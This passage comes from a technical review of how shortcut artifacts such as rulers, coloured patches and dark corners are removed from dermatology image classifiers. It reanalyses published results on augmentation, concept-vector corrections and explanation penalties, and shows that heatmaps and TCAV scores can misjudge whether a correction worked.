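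Adding the artifact to every training image creates the opposite problem to erasure. With an insertion probability of 1, the network never trains on a lesion without an inserted frame. The Vision Transformer still performed well, but EfficientNet-B2's F1 on images without inserted frames fell to 73.0%.

Some teams enlarge their training sets with synthetic lesion images instead, which can unintentionally change the correlations. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, annotated 2,000 real images and 4,000 synthetic ones from two kinds of GAN. Frames appeared in 251 of 1,000 real malignant images, and in 365 and 381 of 1,000 synthetic malignant images from the two GANs. The frames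 in synthetic benign images were almost invisible, while those in synthetic malignant images were large and black. The correlation for rulers reversed, from more common in malignant images in the real data (287 against 211) to more common in benign images from both GANs.

Adding 15,000 synthetic malignant images to the training set had inconsistent effects. With one GAN, the average number of predictions switched by adding a frame fell from 129 to 59 out of 7,530, and with the other it rose to 223. The number varied greatly between frame designs, with a standard deviation of 119 for the classifier trained on real data, so the first GAN's apparent improvement is uncertain. With the second GAN, the number of predictions switched by dense hair rose from 109 to 439. Adding synthetic lesions therefore does not replace adding a chosen artifact at a controlled rate.

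### Heatmaps that move while the reliance stays

Pewton and colleagues also trained two networks with synthetic dark corners superimposed on the training images. One set of corners had a hard edge, and the other had a more realistic blurred edge. They concluded that augmentation taught the network to ignore dark corners, but their results for the largest corners do not support this.

They tested every network on the original images and on versions with the dark corners removed by cropping, enlarging and inpainting. Because half the lesions are melanomas, the share of all images that each network called melanoma can be calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity. They also measured the average brightness of heatmaps, made with a common method called Grad-CAM, in the lesion area and in the dark corners. A positive difference (lesion area minus corners) means the heatmap concentrates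 on the lesion area.

| Training images | Heatmap brightness, lesion area minus corners | Called melanoma, corners present | Called melanoma, corners removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dark corners | −48.4 | 99.0% | 69.0% | +30.0 |
| Hard-edged synthetic corners | +24.3 | 91.5% | 58.5% | +33.0 |
| Realistic synthetic corners | +8.7 | 29.5% | 51.0% | −21.5 |

The network trained with hard-edged corners had the best heatmaps by this measure, but the correction had hidden its reliance on the corners rather than removed it. Large dark corners raised its share of melanoma diagnoses by 33 points, slightly more than in the uncorrected network. An auditor using the heatmaps would have seen the focus move from the corners to the lesion and wrongly judged the correction a success.

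In the network trained with realistic corners, dark corners made a melanoma diagnosis less likely rather than more. On images with large corners, specificity rose from 0.01 to 0.80, but sensitivity was only 0.39, so the network missed most of the cancers. Medium corners had hardly affected the uncorrected network, but after realistic augmentation they shifted predictions about 13 points away from melanoma.

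These differences measure reliance only approximately, because removing the corners enlarges the lesion and replaces a large area with invented skin. However, the comparison between the networks does not depend on a single inpainting method, since a second method gives differences of +38, +40 and −10 points. All three networks also performed poorly on the original images with large corners, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.63.

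The failure may have occurred because synthetic corners differ from real ones in ways that people do not notice. When Pewton and colleagues raised the contrast of real dark corners, faint patterns appeared, radiating from the edge of the field of view, probably because light leaked from the dermatoscope. A network that learns to ignore a plain black border may not ignore these patterns. The earlier study by Pewton and Yap suggests the same gap between heatmaps and behaviour, since removing dark corners moved the heatmaps towards the lesion but changed classification performance only marginally.

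### Edits that leave their own traces

An edit can also give the network a new shortcut. In the experiment on coloured patches, inpainted skin appeared in nearly half of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones, so it predicted the label as well as the patches had. Nauta and colleagues tested for this by inpainting random ellipses in test images that had never had a patch. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 for the original classifier and from 0.868 to 0.793 for the retrained one.

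They saw no strong evidence that the classifier associated inpainting with benign lesions, but their results leave more room for doubt. On about 500 malignant test images, random inpainting made the original classifier miss about 16 more cancers and the retrained one about 37 more. Learning to associate inpainting with benign lesions would produce this kind of difference, though some of the inpainted ellipses also covered parts of lesions. They propose inpainting random areas of other training images as well. If inpainting is equally common in both classes, it no longer predicts the label.

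*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) edits nearly everything outside the lesion. It targets the tone of the surrounding skin, which can be a shortcut even though it is not an artifact in the sense used here. The method uses a classifier's heatmaps to locate the lesion, keeps the pixels inside that area, repaints the rest with textured synthetic skin in a range of tones, and trains a new classifier on the original and repainted images.

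Rulers in HAM10000 often appear in the upper right, and the heatmap often highlights them, so the mask would preserve them as if they were part of the lesion. Attia and Mukherjee therefore set the heatmap to zero in the top 30% and right-hand 40% of every image before they build the mask. The rulers stay in the original training images, but in the repainted copies synthetic skin covers that corner, including any part of a lesion that extends into it.

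The classifiers were tested on 150 lesions, each shown against six synthetic skin tones. The diagnosis changed in 19.8% of the comparisons for the ordinary classifier and 5.4% for the corrected one. Their accuracy on unedited images was similar, at 84.8% and 83.6%. However, the share of heatmap weight inside the lesion on those images was lower for the corrected classifier, at 0.44 compared with 0.55. An audit based on that share would have rejected a correction that made the diagnosis much more stable, which is the reverse of the error with dark corners.

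The details of the edit also mattered in Attia and Mukherjee's comparisons. Random backgrounds that did not resemble skin worked as well as realistic tones (81.6% and 81.0% accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds). An early version that filled the background with a single flat colour reached 78.7% on unedited images but only 56.4% on swapped backgrounds, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the flat colour had become a new shortcut. Early versions also edited the two classes unequally, so the flat background may have predicted the label. When they later applied the textured edit only to melanomas, the gap between training and test accuracy widened from 16 to 20 points, which they attribute to overfitting to the synthetic backgrounds.

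The improvement Attia and Mukherjee report is less certain outside their own test images. The same procedure generated the backgrounds for training and testing, so the corrected classifier's stability may come partly from having trained on similar backgrounds. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using separate image generators for training and auditing, and still finds that edited training images reduced a classifier's reliance on the view from which an X-ray was taken. On 100 real images of darker skin, Attia and Mukherjee's corrected classifier got 66 right and the ordinary one got 64. They did not compare predictions on the same image with and without a ruler, so their results do not establish whether either classifier relies on rulers.

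## Does suppressing a concept direction remove the reliance?

Editing an artifact out of training images, or into them, requires masks or convincing copies, and neither exists for an artifact that covers the whole picture, such as a colour cast. Several corrections therefore change the network's activations instead. The team labels each image as having the artifact or not, uses those labels to estimate a direction in activation space called a concept activation vector (CAV), and stops the output from depending on the activations' position along that direction. This removes the reliance only if the direction captures how the artifact changes the activations.

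### Estimating the direction

A CAV is computed from a list of numbers for each image. Dreyer and colleagues use the strongest response of each channel in the last convolutional layer, where each channel responds to one kind of pattern across the image. They compare images with and without the artifact within a single class, such as melanoma, because pooling the classes would make the direction also reflect differences between melanomas and other lesions.

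The classifier behind the usual CAV is most often a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The alternative, the difference between the groups' average activations, is also called a signal CAV. Up to a constant factor, it is the covariance of the activations with the artifact label:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, t is 1 if the image has the artifact and 0 if it doesn't, and a bar marks an average over all images. If a fraction q of the n images has the artifact, this sum equals nq(1 − q) times the difference between the average activations of images with and without the artifact.

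The two methods respond differently to a change of scale. If one activation becomes ten times larger in every image, the shift that the artifact causes in it also becomes ten times larger, and so does its entry in the signal CAV. In a classifier, however, a tenth of the weight on that activation now gives the same result, so the classifier's entry shrinks and its direction turns away from the true shift. Pahde and colleagues derive this for logistic regression, another linear classifier. They also found that rescaling the activations beforehand improves the usual CAV but does not make it as accurate as the signal CAV.

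In tests by Dreyer and colleagues, signal CAVs had over 90% overall alignment with the true shift, compared with under 60% for the other CAVs. When the researchers used each kind of CAV to correct VGG-16, the signal CAV also gave the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in all three controlled experiments.

Those experiments used computer-inserted artifacts, and real ones are harder to capture. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) cut coloured patches (which they call band-aids) and ink marks out of ISIC 2019 images and superimposed them on clean images to measure the shift in the model's activations. They compared that shift with signal CAVs estimated from images in which the artifacts occur naturally. The alignment in VGG16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 was 0.48, 0.17 and −0.08 for patches, and 0.44, 0.19 and −0.01 for ink. The EfficientNet-B0 directions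 were almost unrelated to the shift the artifacts caused. These figures average the alignment over single images, which gives lower values than comparing with the average shift, so they overstate the contrast with the 90% above. Signal CAVs estimated from the superimposed pairs aligned better, at 0.41 to 0.61, and the team used those for its corrections.

### From a direction to a correction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) introduced a family of corrections called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

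The simplest member, projective ClArC (P-ClArC), needs no training. It replaces the activations a of every test image with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z⁻))

where v is the CAV scaled to length 1 and z⁻ is the average activation of images without the artifact. If v = (1, 0) and z⁻ = (1, 2), an image with activations (5, 3) becomes (1, 3). Every image ends up at the same position along v, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

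Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the same formula during a short period of further training (fine-tuning), but with z⁺, the average activation of images that have the artifact. It is the counterpart of pasting the artifact into every training image, and it has a similar weakness. All the images now share the same position c along v. If a linear final step gives that position a weight w and adds a constant b, the score contains a fixed amount, wc + b. Training adjusts this sum until the predictions are right on average, but different values of w and b can give the same sum, so nothing drives w all the way to zero. Shifting only some images in each class would avoid this, because the position would then vary without predicting the label.

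Dreyer and colleagues argue that such indirect methods may leave part of the reliance in place. Their own version, right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), fine-tunes the network with an extra term in the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ (∇f · h)²

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, h is the CAV, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team freezes every layer up to the one where it measured the CAV, because the artifact's direction would otherwise change during training. The frozen layers therefore encode the artifact as clearly as before, and the correction changes only how the later layers use it.

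An artifact that raises the output for one class and lowers the output for another could leave their sum unchanged. To prevent this, Dreyer and colleagues give each output a random sign for each image. They can also apply the penalty to a single class. In an experiment with everyday photographs, VGG-16 learned to ignore a timestamp when recognising one species of fish, without becoming noticeably worse at recognising digital clocks and other objects for which similar features are useful.

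Reactive ClArC, the method that Bareeva and colleagues propose, applies the projection only when a condition holds. One version acts when the network predicts a class that the artifact accompanies in the training data. Another acts when a separate linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations, and a third requires both. To suppress several artifacts at once, they put the CAVs into the columns of a matrix V and remove the whole space that the columns span:

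a′ = a − V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ (a − z⁻)

### A pattern hidden in the pixels

Dreyer and colleagues tested three members of the family on ISIC 2019 with a barely visible artifact. They overwrote the last two or three of the eight binary digits in each colour value with a text message, which changes the value by at most 7 out of 255. They did this in 8% of the melanoma images for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 and in 12.5% for ResNet-18, so the pattern predicted melanoma.

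After fine-tuning, they measured accuracy over eight lesion classes on clean test images and on test images that all contained the pattern. The gap between the two accuracies is a coarser measure than R because it misses probability changes that don't alter the number of correct diagnoses. The last two columns give the TCAV score, ideally 0.5, and the average size of the sensitivity along the CAV.

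| Network | Correction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with pattern | Gap | TCAV score | Size of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | none | 76.2% | 34.9% | 41.3 | 0.84 | 3.68 |
| VGG-16 | P-ClArC | 75.1% | 49.0% | 26.1 | 0.77 | 2.86 |
| VGG-16 | A-ClArC | 75.2% | 49.5% | 25.7 | 0.65 | 2.14 |
| VGG-16 | RR-ClArC | 74.3% | 57.0% | 17.3 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 81.8% | 56.8% | 25.0 | 1.00 | 8.19 |
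| ResNet-18 | P-ClArC | 60.8% | 59.9% | 0.9 | 1.00 | 8.75 |
| ResNet-18 | A-ClArC | 77.1% | 65.0% | 12.1 | 0.98 | 1.83 |
| ResNet-18 | RR-ClArC | 78.5% | 71.2% | 7.3 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 84.2% | 62.9% | 21.3 | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | P-ClArC | 19.7% | 29.6% | −9.9 | 1.00 | 13.79 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | A-ClArC | 77.7% | 72.8% | 4.9 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RR-ClArC | 78.7% | 75.6% | 3.1 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

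RR-ClArC gave every network its highest accuracy on images with the pattern, and the improvements were far larger than the standard errors of about one point. But the TCAV score does not show how much reliance is left. VGG-16 had the best score of the three corrected networks, an almost perfect 0.49, yet it relied on the pattern most. The pattern still lowered its accuracy by 17 percentage points. ResNet-18 had the worst score, 0.76, but its accuracy fell by less than half as much.

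The good scores are also weak evidence because the penalty and the score use the same quantity. RR-ClArC pushes ∇f · h towards zero, and the TCAV score is the share of images in which ∇f · h is positive. A score near 0.5 may show only that training reduced the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues also report the size of the sensitivity, but this is computed from the same product. The sensitivity fell by 97% to 99% in all three networks, while the gap shrank by 58% in VGG-16, 71% in ResNet-18 and 85% in EfficientNet-B0. Accuracy is the only one of the three measures that does not depend on the CAV.

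Differences in architecture may explain why the scores are misleading. After the last convolutional layer, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 mostly just average the activations and apply one linear step. The sensitivity is therefore almost the same for every image and has the same sign for nearly all of them, so the score can stay far from 0.5 even when the effect is tiny. VGG-16 has three more layers there, so its output can be flat around each training image and still change over the full shift that the pattern causes.

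Some of the remaining gap may not come from a learned shortcut. Overwriting the last digits also destroys a little of the image, so even a network that had never trained on the pattern might lose some accuracy. Putting random digits in the same places would serve as the neutral edit and show how much accuracy is lost this way.

The P-ClArC results show why the gap is not enough either. P-ClArC nearly closed the gap in ResNet-18, but mainly by lowering clean accuracy by 21 points. In EfficientNet-B0, clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 19.7%, so the suppression clearly came from general damage to the model.

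The TCAV scores for P-ClArC are misleading in another way. The projection fixes the position along v, so changes along v before the projection cannot affect the output. A score measured before the projection would be zero, because no image would have a positive sensitivity. The reported scores of 0.77 and 1.00 presumably measure the slope of the unchanged later layers along v, where the images no longer differ.

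### A black circle and a vision transformer

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, ran a similar test with a visible artifact. They inserted a black circular border, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, into 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. They also measured what share of each heatmap's total weight fell on the border. They made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels.

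| Network | Correction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with circle | Heatmap weight on circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | none | 85% | 25% | 45% |
| VGG16 | P-ClArC | 42% | 58% | 21% |
| VGG16 | Reactive P-ClArC | 84% | 59% | 21% |
| VGG16 | RR-ClArC | 82% | 64% | 28% |
| ResNet50 | none | 87% | 28% | 55% |
| ResNet50 | P-ClArC | 82% | 59% | 44% |
| ResNet50 | Reactive P-ClArC | 87% | 60% | 42% |
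| ResNet50 | RR-ClArC | 86% | 76% | 42% |
| Vision Transformer | none | 81% | 27% | 16% |
| Vision Transformer | P-ClArC | 81% | 30% | 14% |
| Vision Transformer | Reactive P-ClArC | 81% | 30% | 14% |
| Vision Transformer | RR-ClArC | 81% | 31% | 14% |

ResNet50 shows the same pattern as VGG-16 in the earlier experiment. RR-ClArC brought ResNet50's TCAV score to exactly 0.5, but the circle still lowered accuracy by 10 points. The heatmaps do not rank the corrections correctly either. RR-ClArC and the reactive projection both left 42% of ResNet50's heatmap weight on the circle, but accuracy with the circle present differed by 16 points between them.

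The Vision Transformer is the clearest case of hidden reliance. RR-ClArC reduced the average size of its sensitivity along the CAV from 1.47 to 0.00, so an audit of that sensitivity would find nothing left to correct. Yet accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%, 50 points below the accuracy on clean images. Sensitivity also fell to 0.00 in two other tests, but accuracy stayed at 42% on endoscopy images with timestamps and rose only from 25% to 31% on brightened chest X-rays.

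P-ClArC removes all differences between images along the CAV. If most of the circle's effect travelled along that direction, the projection should have restored much of the lost accuracy, but accuracy rose only to 30%. An output that is flat only near each image cannot explain this result, because P-ClArC does not depend on slopes. Clean accuracy stayed at 81%, so general damage to the classifier cannot have masked an improvement. Most of the effect must therefore reach the output through directions that the CAV does not capture.

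### Harm to lesion features

P-ClArC halved VGG16's accuracy on clean images, which don't contain the circle artifact. The method assumes that every other feature is perpendicular to the CAV, so images without the artifact should barely differ along it. If a medical feature shares part of that direction, the projection removes some of that feature too, which Bareeva and colleagues call collateral damage.

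For example, suppose one activation responds to reflections and another responds to white, scar-like areas, which can be a sign of melanoma. The estimated CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and z⁻ is zero for simplicity. A lesion with a white area and no reflection has activations (0, 5), and P-ClArC changes them to (−2.4, 3.2). This removes more than a third of the activation for the white area, although the image contains no artifact.

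RR-ClArC can do harm with the same direction, even though it doesn't change the activations. Its penalty is zero only if the two weights satisfy 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0. If the weight on the white area stays at 1, the weight on reflections must be −0.75. Adding a reflection then lowers the predicted probability of melanoma, even though the sensitivity along the CAV is zero. Setting both weights to zero avoids this, but then the network no longer uses the white area.

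Bareeva and colleagues looked for this overlap in a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC 2019. The positions of 500 clean images along the reflection direction varied considerably, and images with pale skin or white patches of skin had especially high values. For all three ISIC artifacts they studied, the CAV also overlapped with the average directions of the lesion classes, so suppressing an artifact could shift the diagnosis of a clean image.

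The damage can grow with the number of artifacts. In an experiment with computer-generated birds, suppressing ten background objects at once reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%. The reactive versions kept it between 92.6% and 93.3% because they left most clean images uncorrected.

A reactive correction still does harm when an image contains both the artifact and the medical feature. In the example above, a lesion with a reflection and a white area has activations (5, 5), which the projection changes to (−0.6, 0.8). This removes almost all the evidence for the white area, even when the detector correctly finds the reflection.

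A correction can also leave accuracy high on clean images without improving it on images that contain the shortcut. In another bird experiment, a green box made VGG16 predict the wrong class. The version of the correction that acts on the predicted class halved the heatmap weight on the box, from 22.7% to 11.3%, and left clean accuracy at 98.8%. But accuracy on images with the box stayed at 27.3%, the same as without correction.

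### Patches, rulers, ink and reflections in real images

Researchers must find a real artifact before they can estimate its direction. To find artifacts, Pahde and colleagues calculate how much each channel in a layer contributes to the prediction for each image, group images with similar contributions, and inspect the unusual groups. In a ResNet50 trained on ISIC 2019, this revealed groups with rulers among the melanomas, coloured patches among the moles, and ink and reflections among the benign keratoses.

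The next step is to train an SVM on the first examples and rank all the other images along its direction. A person checks the highest-ranking images, corrects the labels and repeats the process. An SVM suits this task better than a signal CAV because the aim is to separate the images rather than describe the shift. In all three architectures, the direction for rulers ranked a random image with a ruler above a random image without one at least 99% of the time. The ranking also revealed images with rulers that earlier annotators had missed.

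This shows that the networks encode rulers, and the groups suggest that the networks use them, but neither result measures how much the networks rely on them. The corrections that Pahde and colleagues tested on ISIC 2019 targeted the inserted circle, so the good results for detecting rulers do not show that a correction would remove them.

Bareeva and colleagues corrected networks for real artifacts, suppressing coloured patches, ink and reflections together. They tested the networks on clean images, on images that naturally contain one of these artifacts, and on a separate set in which they had superimposed a real reflection on every image.

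| Network | Correction | Clean images | Natural artifacts | Superimposed reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 83.3% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-18 | P-ClArC | 61.0% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Reactive, by class | 83.3% | 80.4% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Reactive, by detector | 83.0% | 82.1% | 46.2% |
| VGG16 | none | 79.5% | 78.6% | 20.1% |
| VGG16 | P-ClArC | 63.8% | 76.8% | 56.8% |
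| VGG16 | Reactive, by class | 78.2% | 78.6% | 47.7% |
| VGG16 | Reactive, by detector | 79.2% | 82.1% | 27.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 85.3% | 83.9% | 57.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | P-ClArC | 51.5% | 60.7% | 51.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reactive, by class | 78.6% | 58.9% | 65.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Reactive, by detector | 83.5% | 60.7% | 59.8% |

P-ClArC appears to have left EfficientNet-B0 unable to tell lesion types apart. The network's accuracy on clean images was 51.5%, and its F1 score was 8.5%. A network that classified every lesion as a mole would produce both figures if 51.5% of the images were moles, because its F1 would be 68% for moles and zero for the other seven classes, which averages to 8.5%. The reactive versions avoided most of this damage.

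Accuracy on images with natural artifacts is weak evidence about reliance, because the patches occur beside moles and a network that uses them gets those images right. The sample also appears to be only 56 images, since every percentage in that column is a multiple of 1/56. The changes in ResNet-18 and VGG16 would then amount to one or two images. EfficientNet-B0 would have classified 13 or 14 fewer images correctly, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether it could no longer use the artifacts or the correction removed information about the lesions.

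The superimposed reflections give a better test, because they appear in every class. The best correction for each network still left accuracy 20 to 24 points below the uncorrected network's accuracy on clean images. Some of that loss may come from reflections that hide part of the lesion, but the results don't show that the reliance was removed. In ResNet-18, both P-ClArC and the version with a detector made accuracy slightly worse than no correction.

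The detector is another weak point. For reflections in VGG16, it was 93.4% accurate on held-out images from the original dataset. But on images with superimposed reflections, projecting only the images the detector flagged gave a classification accuracy of 27.6%, compared with 56.8% when every image was projected. The detector probably missed many of the superimposed reflections. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that a correction may fail to activate when it should, in which case the patient gets a diagnosis from the original network, which still relies on the shortcut.

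## Does penalizing explanations remove the reliance?

RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to a concept direction. Older explanation penalties apply to pixels that someone has marked as part of the artifact in each training image. They avoid errors from a badly estimated CAV, but they work only if a network whose explanation gives the artifact no weight also stops responding to it.

### Two penalties

These methods share one general loss:

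loss = prediction error + λ · explanation error

The explanation error measures how far the network's explanation is from what a person specified. For an artifact, the person specifies zero weight. The number λ sets how much this error counts relative to getting the label right.

"Right for the right reasons" (RRR), which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, uses the gradient as the explanation. Let mᵢ be 1 if pixel i belongs to the artifact and 0 if it doesn't, and let pₖ be the probability of class k. For each image,

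explanation error = Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

With two classes, the gradient in this formula equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the raw score, where p is the probability of malignancy. The penalty is therefore strongest when the network is confident. It is zero at p = 0.5, where a small effect from a patch could most easily change the diagnosis.

*Interpretations are useful* introduces the second method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). It splits the network's raw scores into the patch's contribution and the contribution of everything else, and penalises the patch's contribution. The network computes this split layer by layer as it processes the image. CDEP needs only ordinary training steps, so it takes less memory than RRR, which has to differentiate a gradient. It also lets a team freeze the early layers.

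A contribution of zero does not guarantee zero reliance either. Many networks contain units that pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Contextual decomposition sends the patch's part through such a unit by itself and assigns the remainder of the output to the rest of the image. Suppose the lesion adds 2 to the unit's input and the patch adds −1, so the unit outputs 1. The patch's part alone would give 0, so the method assigns the patch a contribution of 0, even though removing the patch would raise the output to 2.

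### Better AUCs and cleaner heatmaps

The CDEP experiment used 21,654 ISIC images, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half the benign images contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. To make the masks, each image was divided into regions of similar colour, and those whose average colour differed clearly from light skin were selected. Only the final layers of a pretrained VGG16 were trained, and the results are averages over three runs.

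| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP gave the best result in every column, and the differences exceed the variation between runs (the standard deviation was below 0.006 for every AUC). But deleting the patch images from the training set gave most of the same improvement on images without patches.

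Neither AUC measures reliance on patches. A network can rank lesions well on patch-free images no matter how strongly it would react to a patch. The AUC over all images is an average of two others, one comparing cancers with patch-free benign lesions and one comparing cancers with patched benign lesions. If half the benign test images have patches, the second works out at 0.97 to 0.99 for all four networks, including the one that never trained on a patch, so there was almost no room to see a difference.

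Neither the training set nor the two test sets contained the dangerous case, a cancer with a patch beside it. The penalty applies only where there is a patch to mark, so it never acted on a malignant image. The network learned to give patches no weight beside benign lesions, but this may not carry over to cancers. Nauta and colleagues inserted patches into malignant images and found a large effect even after erasing every patch from the training set.

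Grad-CAM heatmaps showed less weight on the patches after CDEP, wherever they were in the image, which looked like a success. The improvement seemed greatest for patches whose colour was far from light skin, and the researchers suggest that the network can identify those more easily. The masks could also be responsible, because a method that finds patches by colour is most likely to miss the skin-coloured ones, and CDEP does not penalize the network for giving weight to a patch without a mask.

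RRR's poor result is weak evidence against penalising gradients in general. Memory limits forced the researchers to use batches of 16 images, higher learning rates made training fail, and they could not try many settings. On a simpler task, in which a grey square in a corner of the image indicated the digit shown, RRR reached 99.0% accuracy and CDEP 97.2%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary training.

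In another digit experiment, the researchers did test the networks with a misleading shortcut. Each digit had its own colour during training, and the colours were inverted for the test. Ordinary training and RRR both reached only 0.2% accuracy, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the networks followed the colour. CDEP reached 31.0%, so it clearly reduced the reliance on colour, but the network still got more than two-thirds of the digits wrong.

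### Removal, or a shift towards "benign"?

Heo and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same ISIC images using a smaller network with four convolutional layers and no pretraining. They divided the test images into benign lesions without a patch, benign lesions with a patch, and cancers, and reported accuracy for each group. They also reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the three, which shows whether a network with good average accuracy does badly on one group. They calculated it by averaging the lowest group accuracy from each of three runs, so it can be lower than the average for any single group.

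| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, with patch | Cancers | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 55.9% |
| RRR | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

CDEP raised accuracy on patch-free benign lesions by 16 points and lowered it on cancers by 17. The network may only be calling more lesions benign, which would also happen if the threshold for calling a lesion cancer were raised.

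The three accuracies allow a rough check if we assume that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that all the curves have the same width. Each accuracy then gives the distance between the group's average score and the threshold, in standard deviations. After CDEP, the average score had moved towards "benign" by 0.44 standard deviations for patch-free benign lesions, 0.48 for patched benign lesions and 0.52 for cancers. These shifts are almost equal, which is what a change of threshold would produce.

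A network that relies on patches also treats the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. If CDEP removed this reliance, patch-free lesions should move towards "benign", as they did, but the gap between patched and patch-free benign lesions should also close. On the same scale, that gap was 1.66 before CDEP and 1.70 after it. The accuracies therefore don't show that the patch lost influence. They don't rule it out either, because the bell curves are an assumption and accuracy on patched lesions varied by 2.4 points between the ordinary runs, enough to hide a moderate reduction.

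Heo and colleagues do not report an AUC for the patch-free images, which would show whether the network had become better or worse at telling cancers from benign lesions. Testing whether the network still relies on the patch requires adding patches to images of cancers and comparing the outputs before and after.

*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes a measurement of this kind. The researchers gradually blended five different patches into each of ten melanomas that the network had classified correctly, and measured how steeply the output changed along the way. They compared ResNet18 networks trained on data in which half the nevi had patches, networks trained on lesions without patches, and networks trained only on everyday photographs. The networks trained on data with patches responded most strongly. Those trained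 on lesions without patches responded less than those trained only on everyday photographs, so their response is a natural reference level for a corrected network. Because the method follows the whole path from no patch to full patch, it would also detect a response that is flat at both ends.

Pahde and colleagues also tested RRR on the black circle they had inserted, which appeared in test images of every class. With exact masks, RRR raised ResNet50's accuracy on images with the circle from 28% to 51%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87% to 84%. The correction removed part of the reliance but left a gap of 33 points between clean images and those with the circle.

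The audit signals barely reflected the improvement. The share of heatmap weight on the circle fell only from 55% to 53%, and the TCAV score moved slightly further from 0.5. In recordings of heart activity with inserted noise, RRR reduced false alarms caused by the noise from 43% to 32%, but the share of relevance on the noisy segment rose from 48% to 57%. An auditor who had only these signals would have rejected a correction that helped somewhat.

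### Why a zero gradient is not enough

RRR can succeed completely by its own measure and still leave the output free to change, as in the earlier example of a curve that is flat at both ends. What limits the change between the two ends is how quickly the gradient itself can vary. If the slope is zero at an image and cannot change faster than a rate M, then an edit of size δ changes the output by at most

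M · δ² / 2

The change is limited only if M is limited. A small M means a smooth function, and the theorem of Heo and colleagues is about smoothness.

They consider a function f of two inputs, x₁, which matters, and x₂, which is the shortcut. They infer f with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that starts from a probability distribution over curves. Each input has a length scale θ, the distance over which the curve can change appreciably. Let ρ be the expected value of 1/θ², so that a small ρ means a very smooth curve. They then require the slope in x₂ to be exactly zero at every training point, which amounts to a perfect RRR score, and derive

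f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δρ · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

where Θ stands for an expression that grows at the same rate as the one in brackets. This is a lower bound, so it states how much the output changes at least. It grows with the size of the edit, and the only way to make it small is to make ρ small. In other words, a flat slope at the training points protects against a real edit only if the whole function is very smooth.

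The proof covers a simple statistical model, and one step assumes that the edit is small compared with the distance to the nearest training point. It explains a mechanism but does not give numerical predictions for an image classifier. Heo and colleagues derive a similar result for a two-layer neural network. Even if its gradient for the irrelevant inputs is zero at every training image, the change under an edit still grows with the size of the edit multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights reduce this change, and weight decay, an extra penalty on large weights, is a standard way to get them.

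Smoothing can't be limited to the artifact, so the small weights that make the network less responsive to it also make the network less responsive to the lesion's border and colour. RRR can cause the same problem on its own, because a network can reduce its gradients inside the mask by reducing them everywhere.

In an experiment by Heo and colleagues, the absolute gradient, which RRR penalises, was a very poor guide to how much two networks used a shortcut. One half of each picture showed a digit, and the other half showed a simple colour pattern that revealed the answer. RRR reduced the typical gradient in the pattern half to 0.0023, while a network trained with one of the team's own methods had a gradient of 6.7 there, almost 3,000 times larger. But relative to the gradient in the digit half, the RRR network's gradient was the larger one, at 0.26 compared with 0.05. When the pattern pointed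 to a wrong digit, the two networks had similar accuracy, at 72.5% and 68.1%.

### Training on altered artifacts

Their alternative is to change the artifact during training and require the same diagnosis. For an image x with label y and mask m, the loss becomes

loss(x, y) + α · max loss(x + ε · m, y), over all ε with |ε| ≤ κ

The second term looks for the change ε to the masked pixels that hurts the network most, with no pixel changing by more than κ. The number α sets the weight of this term. There are many possible changes, so Heo and colleagues tried three ways of handling them:

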